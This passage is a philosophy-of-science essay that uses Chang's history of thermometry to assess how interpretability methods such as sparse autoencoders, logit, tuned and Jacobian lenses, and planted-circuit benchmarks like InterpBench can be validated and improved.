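Chang says in the interview that epistemic iteration sometimes leads to a dead end, and people then have to go back and choose a new starting point. Chang's example is alchemy, which produced many useful discoveries but no way to make gold. Nothing guarantees at the outset that a line of research will succeed as thermometry did.

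The analogy is also imperfect because Newton's method applies the same formula at every step, while Chang says that epistemic iteration has no such algorithm. For instance, there is no formula for turning a thermoscope into a thermometer. Chang says that philosophers still need to explain more precisely how people get from one stage to the next.

We can also check a result of Newton's method independently by substituting it into f and seeing how close the value is to zero. There was no comparable check for Regnault's thermometers. In science, the stability of successive results is often the main evidence that they are right, whereas in mathematics it only suggests that the latest result may be ready to check in this way.

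### Kelvin's absolute temperature

In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, praised Regnault's work but was not satisfied with the theory behind it. He thought the air thermometer met every practical need. But a strict standard would have to specify one gas at one pressure, so he called the air thermometer's scale an "arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He wanted a scale that did not depend on the properties of any particular substance.

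Thomson based his temperature scale on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, in which heat does work as it passes from a hot body to a cold one. The work that a perfect engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whatever substance the engine uses. He therefore defined the degree so that a unit of heat passing down by one degree would do the same amount of work anywhere on the scale.

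Carnot had assumed that the engine loses no heat. After James Joule convinced Thomson that engines convert some of it into work, Thomson gave a second definition in 1854. If a perfectly reversible engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at temperature T₂, then

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂.

This definition doesn't depend on any particular substance, but it relies on a perfectly reversible engine, which nobody can build. Thomson connected it to real instruments through the concept of an ideal gas, because a thermometer filled with one would give the absolute temperature exactly. He and Joule forced real gases through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would stay at the same temperature, so the small temperature change in a real gas let them estimate how far it departed from the ideal.

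According to their results, reproduced in the NYU notes, an air thermometer would read 299.59 when the absolute temperature was 300 degrees above the melting point of ice. The two scales agree by definition at 0 and 100, and the listed differences between those points were no more than about 0.04 degrees. Regnault's two mercury thermometers had differed from the air thermometer by 1.08 and 5.72 degrees at 300. These results showed that air was a very good choice, although Regnault had no absolute scale to check it against when he chose it.

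However, Joule and Thomson needed ordinary thermometers to measure the temperature changes, so their correction to the air thermometer relied on instruments of the kind they were trying to correct. Chang describes how later work by Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier treated this circle as an iteration. The relation between the pressure p, volume v and absolute temperature T of a real gas is

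pv = (1 − φ)RT,

where R is a constant and φ is a small correction for the gas's departure from the ideal. They estimated φ from the Joule–Thomson results as

φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³,

where p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. We need φ to find T, and T to find φ. But because φ is so small, we can put the uncorrected air-thermometer temperature into the second formula, use the resulting φ in the first to get a better T, and repeat.

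This calculation converges quickly. If R is fixed, each round multiplies the error in T by about 3φ. At standard pressure, this factor is about 0.0035 at the melting point of ice and smaller at higher temperatures. One round therefore reduces an error of half a degree to less than two thousandths of a degree.

Fast convergence does not show that the formula for φ is right, since the numbers in the formula came from experiments with ordinary thermometers. Chang says physicists had to show that the corrections get smaller for each gas and that thermometers with different gases approach the same values. Joule and Thomson had stopped after one correction. Agreement between gases is a much stricter test than repeating a calculation for one gas, because the arithmetic does not guarantee it.

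### One value in each situation

Regnault's test counts disagreement between thermometers as a fault. This assumes what Chang calls the **principle of single value**, that a real property cannot have two values at once in the same situation. Without the principle, two mercury thermometers could read 360.5 and 354.0 in the same place and both be right.

Some operationalists would accept something like this. Tal explains that for the physicist Percy Bridgman, lengths measured with rulers and lengths measured by timing electromagnetic pulses were strictly two quantities, "length-1" and "length-2". Bridgman allowed one name for both when the results agreed within experimental error. But the two mercury thermometers' readings did not agree, so a strict operationalist could say that they measured two kinds of temperature.

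Chang does not think that logic or experience can prove the principle. An experiment could hardly refute it, because a physicist who found two temperatures in one place would blame the thermometers. Chang calls it an ontological principle, one that people rely on because they cannot accept a violation of it as real. *How to Take Realism Beyond Foot-Stamping* (2001) treats this kind of plausibility as a condition for understanding the world, not for truth. Chang concedes that our ontological principles may be false and says we should try to improve them.

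The principle seems a reasonable assumption about temperature. Rejecting it would require a separate temperature, with separate laws of heat, for each kind of glass. But it applies only if the instruments respond to the same property. If they respond to different properties, we should expect different values, and the disagreement is not evidence against either instrument. Regnault could set this possibility aside because his mercury thermometers differed only in their glass.

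### If several types had passed

A minimalist test can support a firmer conclusion, but Chang points out that it isn't guaranteed to produce one. Every type of thermometer might have failed, or several types might each have been comparable and still have disagreed with each other.

Regnault's results show how the second case could have arisen. Thermometers filled with air and with sulphurous acid gas differed by almost three degrees at about 320 °C. If the sulphurous acid gas thermometers had also agreed among themselves at every density, comparability would have given no reason to prefer air. Physicists would have needed another reason, such as Thomson's theory, under which gases that behave more like an ideal gas are preferable.

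A conventionalist would say that physicists could choose the type of thermometer that made the laws of physics simplest. Tal objects that conventionalists neglect how much experiments constrain such choices, and gives the choice of air as an example. This is a good objection to the idea that physicists chose air merely because it was convenient. But in a tie like the one just described, experiments could not narrow the choice any further, and the conventionalist would have a stronger case.

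Chang is less troubled by ties than a realist would be. Chang thinks one tradition can develop in several directions, and that people can sometimes pursue more than one. Psychiatrists once asked Chang whether their categories of illness might be stuck in a "local minimum", a stable arrangement that is not the best one. Chang replied that this was possible, but that reaching a stable place "is worth something". People can build on it, as they built on the air thermometer before Thomson. However, this reply doesn't settle which of two stable systems is correct.

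### Truth or only agreement

Measurements can agree and still be inaccurate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes. If every air thermometer deviates from the true temperature in the same way, comparing them will not reveal the error.

Chang counts a change as progress if it improves a recognised epistemic virtue, such as accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity or explanatory power. Truth may be the ultimate aim of science, but we can't use it to assess a new thermometer because we have no separate access to the true temperature. By Chang's standard, the air thermometer improved on the mercury thermometer because it was more consistent, and Thomson's scale was a further improvement because it applied to any substance. In the interview, Chang says that successive steps may converge, but that "we don't need to pretend" that they converge on absolute truth.

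Some realists have told Chang that a process that does not reach the truth is not very exciting. Chang regards this as part of a larger dispute about realism. A more specific difficulty is that virtues can conflict, and Chang's account does not say how much simplicity justifies a given loss of scope. And unless the virtues are connected with truth, it is hard to see why someone who wants correct readings should care about them. The connection is clearest for consistency, since two readings that contradict each other can't both be right, and less clear for simplicity.

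Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts Chang's history but thinks it supports a modest realism, which he calls **fixed point realism**. On this view, successful measurements correctly represent stable points in the world, such as the boiling point of water, and the pattern of distances between them on a numerical scale. These points and distances should stay the same even if our theory of what temperature is changes completely.

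One of Isaac's two arguments is about convergence. In the early twentieth century, scientists used methods based on different theories to measure Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole (a standard amount of a substance). Jean Perrin used the random motion of small particles suspended in a liquid, while Robert Millikan used the electric charge on drops of oil. Others used the radiation from hot bodies and the blue of the sky. The random motion that Perrin used as evidence was only noise in Millikan's experiment. None of the methods assumed the value of the constant, yet they arrived at similar values. They did all assume that matter consists of particles, so Isaac does not count their agreement as independent proof of that.

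The other argument is about precision. Scientists can often save a classification by redefining its categories, such as by changing what counts as a planet. They have less freedom with numbers, because the distance between 100 and 101 is fixed before anyone measures anything. If repeated measurements of the boiling point differ by a degree, redefining boiling will bring them closer together only if the new definition picks out conditions that really are more stable. Measurements of Avogadro's constant went from two or three significant figures to more than nine by 2014, and Isaac argues that this was possible only because the world is stable in that respect.

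Isaac is right that this is more than coherence among beliefs, since Regnault could not have made his mercury thermometers agree by deciding that they should. But precision does not rule out a shared bias, because an instrument can give the same wrong number every time. Isaac's case therefore depends mostly on convergence, which is persuasive only when the methods could go wrong in different ways.

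For temperature, the argument supports less than Isaac claims until quite late in the history of thermometry. Mercury and alcohol thermometers agreed on which of two objects was hotter, and each could identify a stable boiling point, but they disagreed on the distances between temperatures. The midpoint of the mercury scale was 44 on the alcohol scale. Regnault's air thermometers agreed on distances, but they all relied on the pressure of trapped air, so they were not independent as Perrin's and Millikan's methods were. The case for realism about distances became much stronger when physicists could correct thermometers filled with different gases, each of which departs from an ideal gas in its own way, and check whether they approached the same absolute scale.

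## Whether interpretability can improve as thermometry did

Thermometer makers began with the sense of touch and found situations that always gave the same reading. They checked that instruments of one type agreed, assuming that a body has only one temperature at a time. A later theory explained most of the differences that remained. Interpretability has a possible counterpart to each of these, except perhaps the theory.

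*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Chang's book to support its view that explanations are useful models, but it does not compare networks with thermometers. Neither the paper nor Chang matches the history of interpretability with that of thermometry part by part, so the matches below are suggestions that a reader may dispute.

### Starting judgements and fixed points

The closest equivalent of touch is a researcher's judgement that a label such as "novice user" fits an SAE entry. But a hand in warm water responds to heat, however unreliably, while a researcher may find a label plausible only because of the texts and how a person would do the task. The network's behaviour is a safer starting point because anyone can observe it without an interpretability method. If a model answers "seven" when asked for 3² − 2, some process inside it produced that answer, though many different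 processes could have.

The fixed points are easiest to see in lenses, methods that turn an activation into a ranked list of tokens (words or parts of words). In its final step, a language model multiplies its last activation by a matrix, W_U, that gives every token a score. A lens does something similar with activations from earlier layers. At the last layer, the correct reading is the model's output, which anyone can observe.

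The last layer is a real fixed point, but agreement there does little to validate a lens. Lenses agree at that layer because of how people build them, just as mercury and alcohol thermometers agree at 100 °C because their makers set them to. Lenses disagree at earlier layers, as the thermometers do at temperatures between their fixed points.

Researchers have therefore looked for fixed points in the middle layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) collected six sets of prompts for which a model should have to work out an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one example, the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red", so a good lens should show "Mars" at some intermediate layer.

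These points are less secure than the boiling point of water. A model might have memorised the answer without ever representing Mars. Gurnee and colleagues partly addressed this by swapping the direction for one intermediate concept with the direction for another and checking whether the answer changed to match. When it does, the model was very probably using the intermediate concept, but a failed swap could mean that the model took a shortcut or that the lens found the wrong direction.

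### Do two SAEs agree?

Regnault's test of comparability has a close equivalent for SAEs. Training starts from random numbers set by a "seed", so researchers can train two SAEs on the same activations with different seeds and compare the dictionaries. This test is easier than Regnault's because the SAEs differ only in their starting values, while his thermometers differed in their glass or the density of their air.

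In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired each entry in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with about 131,000 entries, trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of entries were shared. For smaller SAEs on a much smaller model, 42% were shared. Across nine of these smaller SAEs, about 35% of the entries in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

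Some of the unshared entries were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it would be active. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE was almost unrelated to it. Someone who had trained only that other SAE would not have known that this entry was missing.

Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, and Paulo and Belrose say that previous studies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, had found more than 90% of entries shared. Those studies used smaller dictionaries and an older SAE design, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable. It is more worrying that agreement fell as dictionaries grew, since Regnault's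 instruments did not start to give conflicting readings as he improved them.

Two later replies are more optimistic. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reported a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest entries for each activation and set the rest to zero. This figure is the average similarity between paired entries, not the share of entries that recurred, so it includes weak matches. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest had 0.5, the average would be 0.79.

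Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose no two different combinations of k dictionary entries can produce the same activation. If two SAEs then reconstruct every activation perfectly, using k entries for each, and the data are varied enough, their dictionaries must be identical apart from order and scale. The theorem guarantees this for a suitable set of k × C(d, k)² examples, where d is the dictionary size and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from it. With d = 16,384 and k = 64, that is more than 10³⁶⁰ examples. Fewer may be enough in practice, but no real SAE reconstructs perfectly, so the theorem doesn't establish how closely two real SAEs should agree.

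The most thorough reply is from June 2026. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each entry reappeared. On average, an entry had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. They called an entry stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The result depends heavily on the design of the SAE, as these comparisons at similar numbers of active entries show:

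| SAE design | Active entries | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (penalty on total activation) | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK trained at several sparsity levels | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each entry) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Part of the gap between 75% and 30% comes from the smaller model and dictionary, and part from a looser rule for matching, which compares only decoder directions. Removing the stable entries harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues chose that ratio because unstable entries are active less often. Descriptions of unstable entries mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

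So SAEs partly pass Regnault's test. About half of a TopK dictionary in this setting behaves like a comparable instrument, and researchers can identify which half. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable entries collapsed, but the descriptions could still get high automated interpretability scores, so the test detects a difference that those scores miss.

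### Agreement for the wrong reason

High agreement between seeds would not show that the shared entries are the features a network uses. If someone chose a dictionary's directions at random and reused them in every run, agreement would be perfect. Something similar may have happened by accident when Balagansky and colleagues matched SAE features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models and got encouraging results. Paulo and Belrose then learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and concluded that the results probably depended on that shared seed.

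*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) proposes two requirements for explanation methods in general. Each method must first give consistent explanations across related uses, and different methods should then give explanations consistent with each other. The first requirement is needed because several methods can agree and all be wrong. Physicists likewise tested thermometers of the same type against each other before they relied on agreement between thermometers filled with different gases.

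Neither requirement is enough if the methods share an assumption. Most of the SAEs in these comparisons assume that an activation is a sum of a few directions. If a network represents something as a curve, or in another form that does not break up this way, different seeds and designs might all approximate it with similar straight pieces. Paulo and Belrose mention the possibility that each seed might instead settle on a different set of pieces. Disagreement between seeds would then be the only visible sign that the assumption was wrong, and a new design that removed the disagreement would hide the problem.

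### When several answers fit

Regnault could treat two different readings as a fault because he assumed that a body has one temperature. Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits in a tiny XOR network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, which is a problem for the equivalent assumption that a network's behaviour has one circuit.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Descriptions of an animal by its organs and by its cells would not count as incompatible, because they simplify the animal in different ways.

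Having so many answers makes both agreement and disagreement between teams weaker evidence. If two teams each chose one of the 85 circuits at random, they would agree about once in 85 attempts, and neither would have made a mistake when they differed. If they agreed regularly, the most likely explanation would be a shared preference, such as for the smallest circuit. Their agreement would then be evidence about how they search, but little evidence about which circuit the network relies on.

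*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of such ties. In underspecification, the evidence is too limited to choose between explanations, as when several probes fit the same data equally well. In overdetermination, the network contains several pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour. Researchers have seen signs of this in language models, where removing one component sometimes changes little because others compensate. Someone who saw no change might conclude that the component did nothing, even though it helped produce the behaviour before it was removed.

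The two causes affect the principle of single value differently. With underspecification, there may still be one right answer, which researchers could find with better evidence. But "which circuit produces this behaviour?" is a bad question when the behaviour is overdetermined, because the correct answer is a set of circuits. Two teams that each report one circuit from the set have both given incomplete answers, and a third team that reports the whole set contradicts neither.

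Preferring simple explanations helps only a little. The paper notes that many incompatible circuits remain even after researchers keep only the faithful and minimal ones, and in one of its examples the two simplest explanations are mirror images of each other. Asking less of an explanation does not help either, because a candidate that fits perfectly will still fit when a question is dropped. A more targeted intervention can separate the candidates if they predict different results for it.

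Some disagreement between SAEs may come from expecting a single value for the wrong quantity. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable entries together occupy nearly the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions change. If so, a claim about the region could be reproducible even when a claim about one direction within it is not. Similarly, two maps with differently rotated grids give a town different coordinates but the same distance to the next town. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this mechanism in artificial data, but they say it may not explain every unstable entry in a real model.

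### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

Chang's self-correction requires people to use a system's own results to find and repair its defects. The history of lenses is short enough to check whether this happened at each step.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies W_U directly to a middle layer's activation. It assumes that a concept points in the same direction there as at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the developers of the logit lens's successor found its readings unreliable in early layers and biased towards certain tokens, and that it failed completely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Some of this evidence came from the lens's own output, but they also measured activations directly and found that their statistical structure differs more between layers that are further apart, which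 explains why the assumption fails.

The successor, the tuned lens of 2023, first transforms the activation h at layer ℓ into A_ℓh + b_ℓ. The matrix A_ℓ and bias b_ℓ are trained so that the result matches the model's final prediction. This made the lens a better predictor at every depth.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens was too good at predicting the model's final output. On the Mars question, its top reading was "red" from 38% of the way through the model, and "Mars" appeared only lower down the list, if at all. In the first third of the model, the matrix A_ℓ had almost no effect. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from the bias, which is the same for every input and so does not depend on the activation.

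To find the defect, Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on prompts with known intermediate concepts. The older logit lens also helped, because it did show "Mars" in the upper layers. They thus used a lens that researchers had already found inadequate as evidence against its replacement, much as Regnault relied on mercury thermometers he did not fully trust.

Their own replacement, the Jacobian lens, appeared in July 2026, a date given in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). It asks how a small change to an activation would alter the model's final activations, at the same position in the text and at later ones. The derivatives that answer this form a matrix called a Jacobian. Averaging over positions and a thousand text samples gives

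J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ],

and the lens applies W_U, after the model's usual rescaling, to J_ℓh_ℓ. A token ranks highly if the activation tends, on average across contexts, to make the model say it now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ changes nothing.

The Jacobian lens recovered more intermediate concepts than its rivals on all six sets of prompts, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. On questions that needed several steps, removing its direction for the intermediate concept disturbed the output about twice as much as removing a rival's. The lens selects directions for their effect on the output, however, so this second result is less impressive than it sounds. The exchange test is fairer because the answer has to change to the one that the new concept implies. This happened substantially more often with the Jacobian lens's directions,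 in three models of different sizes.

The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses through most of the network on the tuned lens's measure, agreement with the model's next prediction. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as "a feature rather than a defect", with good reason, because a lens that always shows the final answer cannot show the steps before it. But the standard changed along with the instrument, and the people who built the new instrument also chose the new test.

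The lens history therefore partly meets Chang's requirement. Researchers used the older lenses' output to find each defect. The latest lens also explains when the first one works, because the two converge in late layers, where J_ℓ has little left to correct. But the decisive test relied on an outside standard, prompts whose intermediate concepts people thought they knew.

The Jacobian lens still gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this is a fact about the model or a fault in the lens. Barez and colleagues also list its restriction to single tokens as a limitation. For example, when a model is dealing with blackmail, the lens may show only the fragment "black".

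### From SAEs to a change of priorities

The SAE sequence relied more on outside standards. Its first major defect was feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. Paulo and Belrose illustrate it with a general entry for words that start with the letter L and a specific entry for "lion". The general entry should be active on "lion" but isn't, because the specific entry also encodes the word's first letter.

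The training objective rewards this. Suppose the activation for "lion" is a + b, where a and b are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that represent "starts with L" and "lion". A dictionary with separate entries for a and b uses both, for a total activation of 2. A dictionary whose "lion" entry points along a + b uses only that entry, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation equally well, but the second has a lower penalty on total activation. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, whose "starts with L" entry has a hidden exception for "lion".

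Chanin and colleagues could find the exceptions because anyone can check whether a word starts with L. They also trained probes to show that the activations contained this information. They could see from the SAE's output which entry had absorbed the feature, but its usual scores, for reconstruction and sparsity, both looked fine.

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues presented in 2025, change the objective to discourage absorption. They nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, and each dictionary must reconstruct the activation using only its own entries. If the smallest dictionary contains "starts with L" but not "lion", the squared error on "lion" is 2 when the "starts with L" entry is inactive and 1 when it is active, so training favors activating it. Bussmann and colleagues found much less absorption but slightly worse reconstruction.

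This repaired a known defect, but tests on practical tasks soon mattered more. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority after poor results on such tasks. The main task was to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message absent from the training data. A simple probe on the raw activations did almost perfectly. Probes that could use only SAE entries did clearly worse on the unfamiliar messages, and training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

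The team judged SAEs by an entirely external standard, and a probe, which is an older and simpler tool, did better. The result helped the team decide where to spend effort, but it didn't show which entries in the SAE's dictionary were wrong, so it led to no corrections in the SAE.

Practical tasks are a valuable check because they do not depend on anyone's idea of a true feature or on using one interpretability method to validate another. But they test only whether a method is useful for a particular job. The probe used labelled examples of harmful messages, whereas an SAE's main attraction is that it might reveal something nobody has thought to label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a method can score well on a useful task for reasons unrelated to what the network learned, so these tests need comparisons with random networks too.

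The purest example of self-correction in SAE research is a less well-known study by Gerasimov and colleagues. They pooled the dictionary entries from several of their SAEs, removed duplicates and used the ones that recurred most often to start a new dictionary. After brief further training, it was more stable than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations nearly as well. They had used flawed instruments to build a more consistent one without knowing which entries were correct. However, the further training made some entries less reproducible again, which suggests that the less stable directions also carry useful information, so keeping only the entries that recur could discard something real.

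### A theory to tie the readings together

Thermometry improved greatly once Thomson defined temperature without reference to any one substance. Interpretability has no comparable definition of a feature. Theoretical work exists, such as *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), but a theory of one lens is closer to a theory of how mercury expands than to a theory of heat.

One result does connect two instruments in the way that the ideal gas connected thermometers. Gurnee and colleagues built a second tool, the template lens, to handle words that span several tokens. For each word w, they collected passages in which w would come next and averaged the model's activations just before it. They then adjusted for how activations vary in general. This involves no derivatives, but a theorem called Stein's lemma relates it to the Jacobian lens:

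E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)].

Here x is the activation, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and g(x) is the probability that the model continues with w. The left side is the average effect of small changes to the activation, which the Jacobian lens roughly measures. The right side uses only averages, as the template lens does. If activations followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and determined g completely, the two tools should find the same direction.

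Real activations are not Gaussian, just as real gases are not ideal, and Gurnee and colleagues offer the argument only as motivation. To match what Joule and Thomson did, someone would have to measure how far activations depart from the ideal case and show that correcting for the departure brings the two lenses' results closer together. So far, the lenses have similar success rates on single-token concepts. This is encouraging, but two instruments can be right equally often and still give different results in individual cases.

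### Convergence or drift

The main reason for optimism is that researchers can repeat experiments on a network exactly and intervene on it freely, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe. Gerasimov and colleagues could compare 96 instruments that differed only in their starting values, which no thermometer maker could have done. Researchers can also make a check that Regnault could not, by changing the supposed quantity inside the network and seeing whether the network's answer changes accordingly.

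However, unlike air, which behaved the same way throughout Regnault's career, the networks that researchers interpret keep changing. The most thorough study of seed agreement, from 2026, still used GPT-2, a 2019 model, for its main experiments. Some tools are easy to apply to new models. The Jacobian lens outperformed competing methods with averages over as few as ten prompts, so it can be recomputed with little computing power. The evidence that its readings are correct is harder to transfer, because researchers have to recheck the known intermediate concepts, the useful range of layers and the intervention tests on each new kind of network.

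A sequence of better-looking tools could be converging on a correct account or merely drifting from one set of assumptions to another. Four kinds of evidence would help to tell these apart:

- **Shrinking disagreement.** If SAEs are converging, better-trained and larger ones should agree more. Longer training does help at first, but in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting the share of unstable entries levelled off at about 8%, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less.
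- **Independent routes.** Tools that fail for different reasons should approach the same answer, as thermometers filled with different gases did. The comparison between the Jacobian and template lenses is a start. Agreement between SAEs of one design counts for much less.
- **A stable test.** A new tool should pass the tests that its predecessors passed, or its developers should show independently what was wrong with those tests. The Jacobian lens fails the tuned lens's test, with a good explanation. If every new lens needed a new test, there would be no common measure of progress.
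- **Repairs that last.** Fixing one defect should not bring back an earlier one.

The last of these has already failed once. Gurnee and colleagues report that the template lens, which they built to overcome the Jacobian lens's restriction to single tokens, sometimes skips to the final answer in early layers. The tuned lens had the same fault, which probably returned because both lenses learn from the model's upcoming output. Newton's method can alternate between two wrong guesses in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues suggest adding causal measurements to the template lens. The case for convergence would be much stronger if the resulting lens read whole words without skipping ahead and agreed with the Jacobian lens on single-token concepts in models that neither had been designed on.

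## Networks built with known features or circuits

In tests like the Mars question, researchers can't be certain which concepts a model uses. They can be surer of the correct answer if they build it into the test system themselves. They can then compare a method's output directly with what they built in.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists also have no list of correct answers for the brain, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried common neuroscience methods on a chip, the MOS 6502. The Apple I used this processor, and an early Atari console used a nearly identical version. Engineers understand the chip at every level, from single transistors to the unit that does arithmetic. A team of enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made an exact simulation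 possible. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours.

Jonas and Kording began with lesions, removing one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Some transistors were necessary for only one game because they do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that the other two games didn't need. From the lesions alone, a neuroscientist might have wrongly concluded that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

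Other methods were misleading in less obvious ways. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, as some neurons respond to features of an image. But none of the five that Jonas and Kording show has a direct role in setting that brightness. Granger causality tests whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. It also wrongly suggested that two independent parts of the instruction decoder communicate, and in one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Someone who did not already know how the chip works could not have told the true findings from the false ones.

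Jonas and Kording conclude that we can hardly expect methods to work on a brain if they fail on a simple processor. They concede that the two are very different, but many of the differences should make the processor easier to analyse. The processor has no randomness and only one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, prefers to test these methods on trained networks, partly because nobody knows how such networks work. Analysts who already know the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing. If the test data are too simple, people may also develop methods that find only the simple mechanisms they expect. Lindsay would instead judge a method by whether its hypotheses hold up in further experiments on the network.

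The first worry applies mainly to methods that rely heavily on the analyst's judgement. An automatic search with fixed settings gives the same output regardless of what the analyst knows, though its developers may have tuned the settings on similar tests. The second worry is harder to dismiss, but Lindsay's alternative can't replace a planted answer because incompatible explanations can pass the same experimental tests, as two algorithms did in the XOR network.

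### Programs compiled into weights

A direct way to build a network with a known circuit is to write the weights instead of training them. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for language models. The code is written in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do.

A simple program might compute, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". One component can mark every "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. An attention head, which moves information between positions, can then average these marks over the text so far. For the input "x a x b", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. A researcher who compiles this program into a network knows which components the network uses and what each one computes, and can check whether a circuit search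 finds them.

Compiled networks give a stronger guarantee than any other kind of testbed, but they are unlike trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of their weights and activations are zero and that they use only a small part of their capacity. A method could find the circuit in a compiled network just by ignoring the zeros, which would not help with a trained one. Compiled networks also lack superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Tracr* also accepts that probably nobody will ever compile a full language model.

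### Circuits trained into a network

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers, each of which Gupta and colleagues trained to contain a specified circuit. In 85 of them, the circuit comes from a compiled program. In the other, it is a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for a grammatical task in GPT-2.

The training uses interchange interventions. The experimenter runs a network on one input, the base, but replaces the activation of one component with the value it would have on another input, the source. The experimenter then makes the matching replacement in the original program. If the component does the job the circuit assigns to it, the network's output should change in the same way as the program's. An earlier training method penalised the network whenever its output after the replacement differed from the program's.

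That method never intervened on components outside the circuit, so they could still affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up three components. The one in the circuit computes 3x + 2, and the other two compute x and −x, which cancel. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, replacing the circuit's component gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as it should. But replacing the second component gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when the output should stay at 5 because that component is outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when they intervene on a component outside the circuit. They trained until the networks passed both kinds of test on every validation example.

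In the trained networks, components outside the circuit had little effect when the experimenters replaced their activations with those from another input, and none when they used an average. Setting the activations to zero revealed some effects. Gupta and colleagues concede that this may mean their circuits are "not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The effects may be because their training method allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant to the output. Replacing a constant with itself changes nothing, but zeroing removes it. The planted circuit is therefore correct for some interventions but may be incomplete for others.

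InterpBench then compared five automatic search methods on 16 of the networks. It scored each method by the probability that the method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found no clear difference between ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, and subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can remove. On the InterpBench networks, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time.

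This comparison shows how useful planted circuits can be, but the way the networks were built may have affected the result. Subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching both did poorly, and both rely on gradients, which measure how the output responds to slight changes. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. A third gradient-based method, which averages gradients over several steps, did about as well as ACDC, so small gradients do not make every such method fail. Still, the methods that did poorly might do better on networks not trained this way.

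### Activations drawn from a known dictionary

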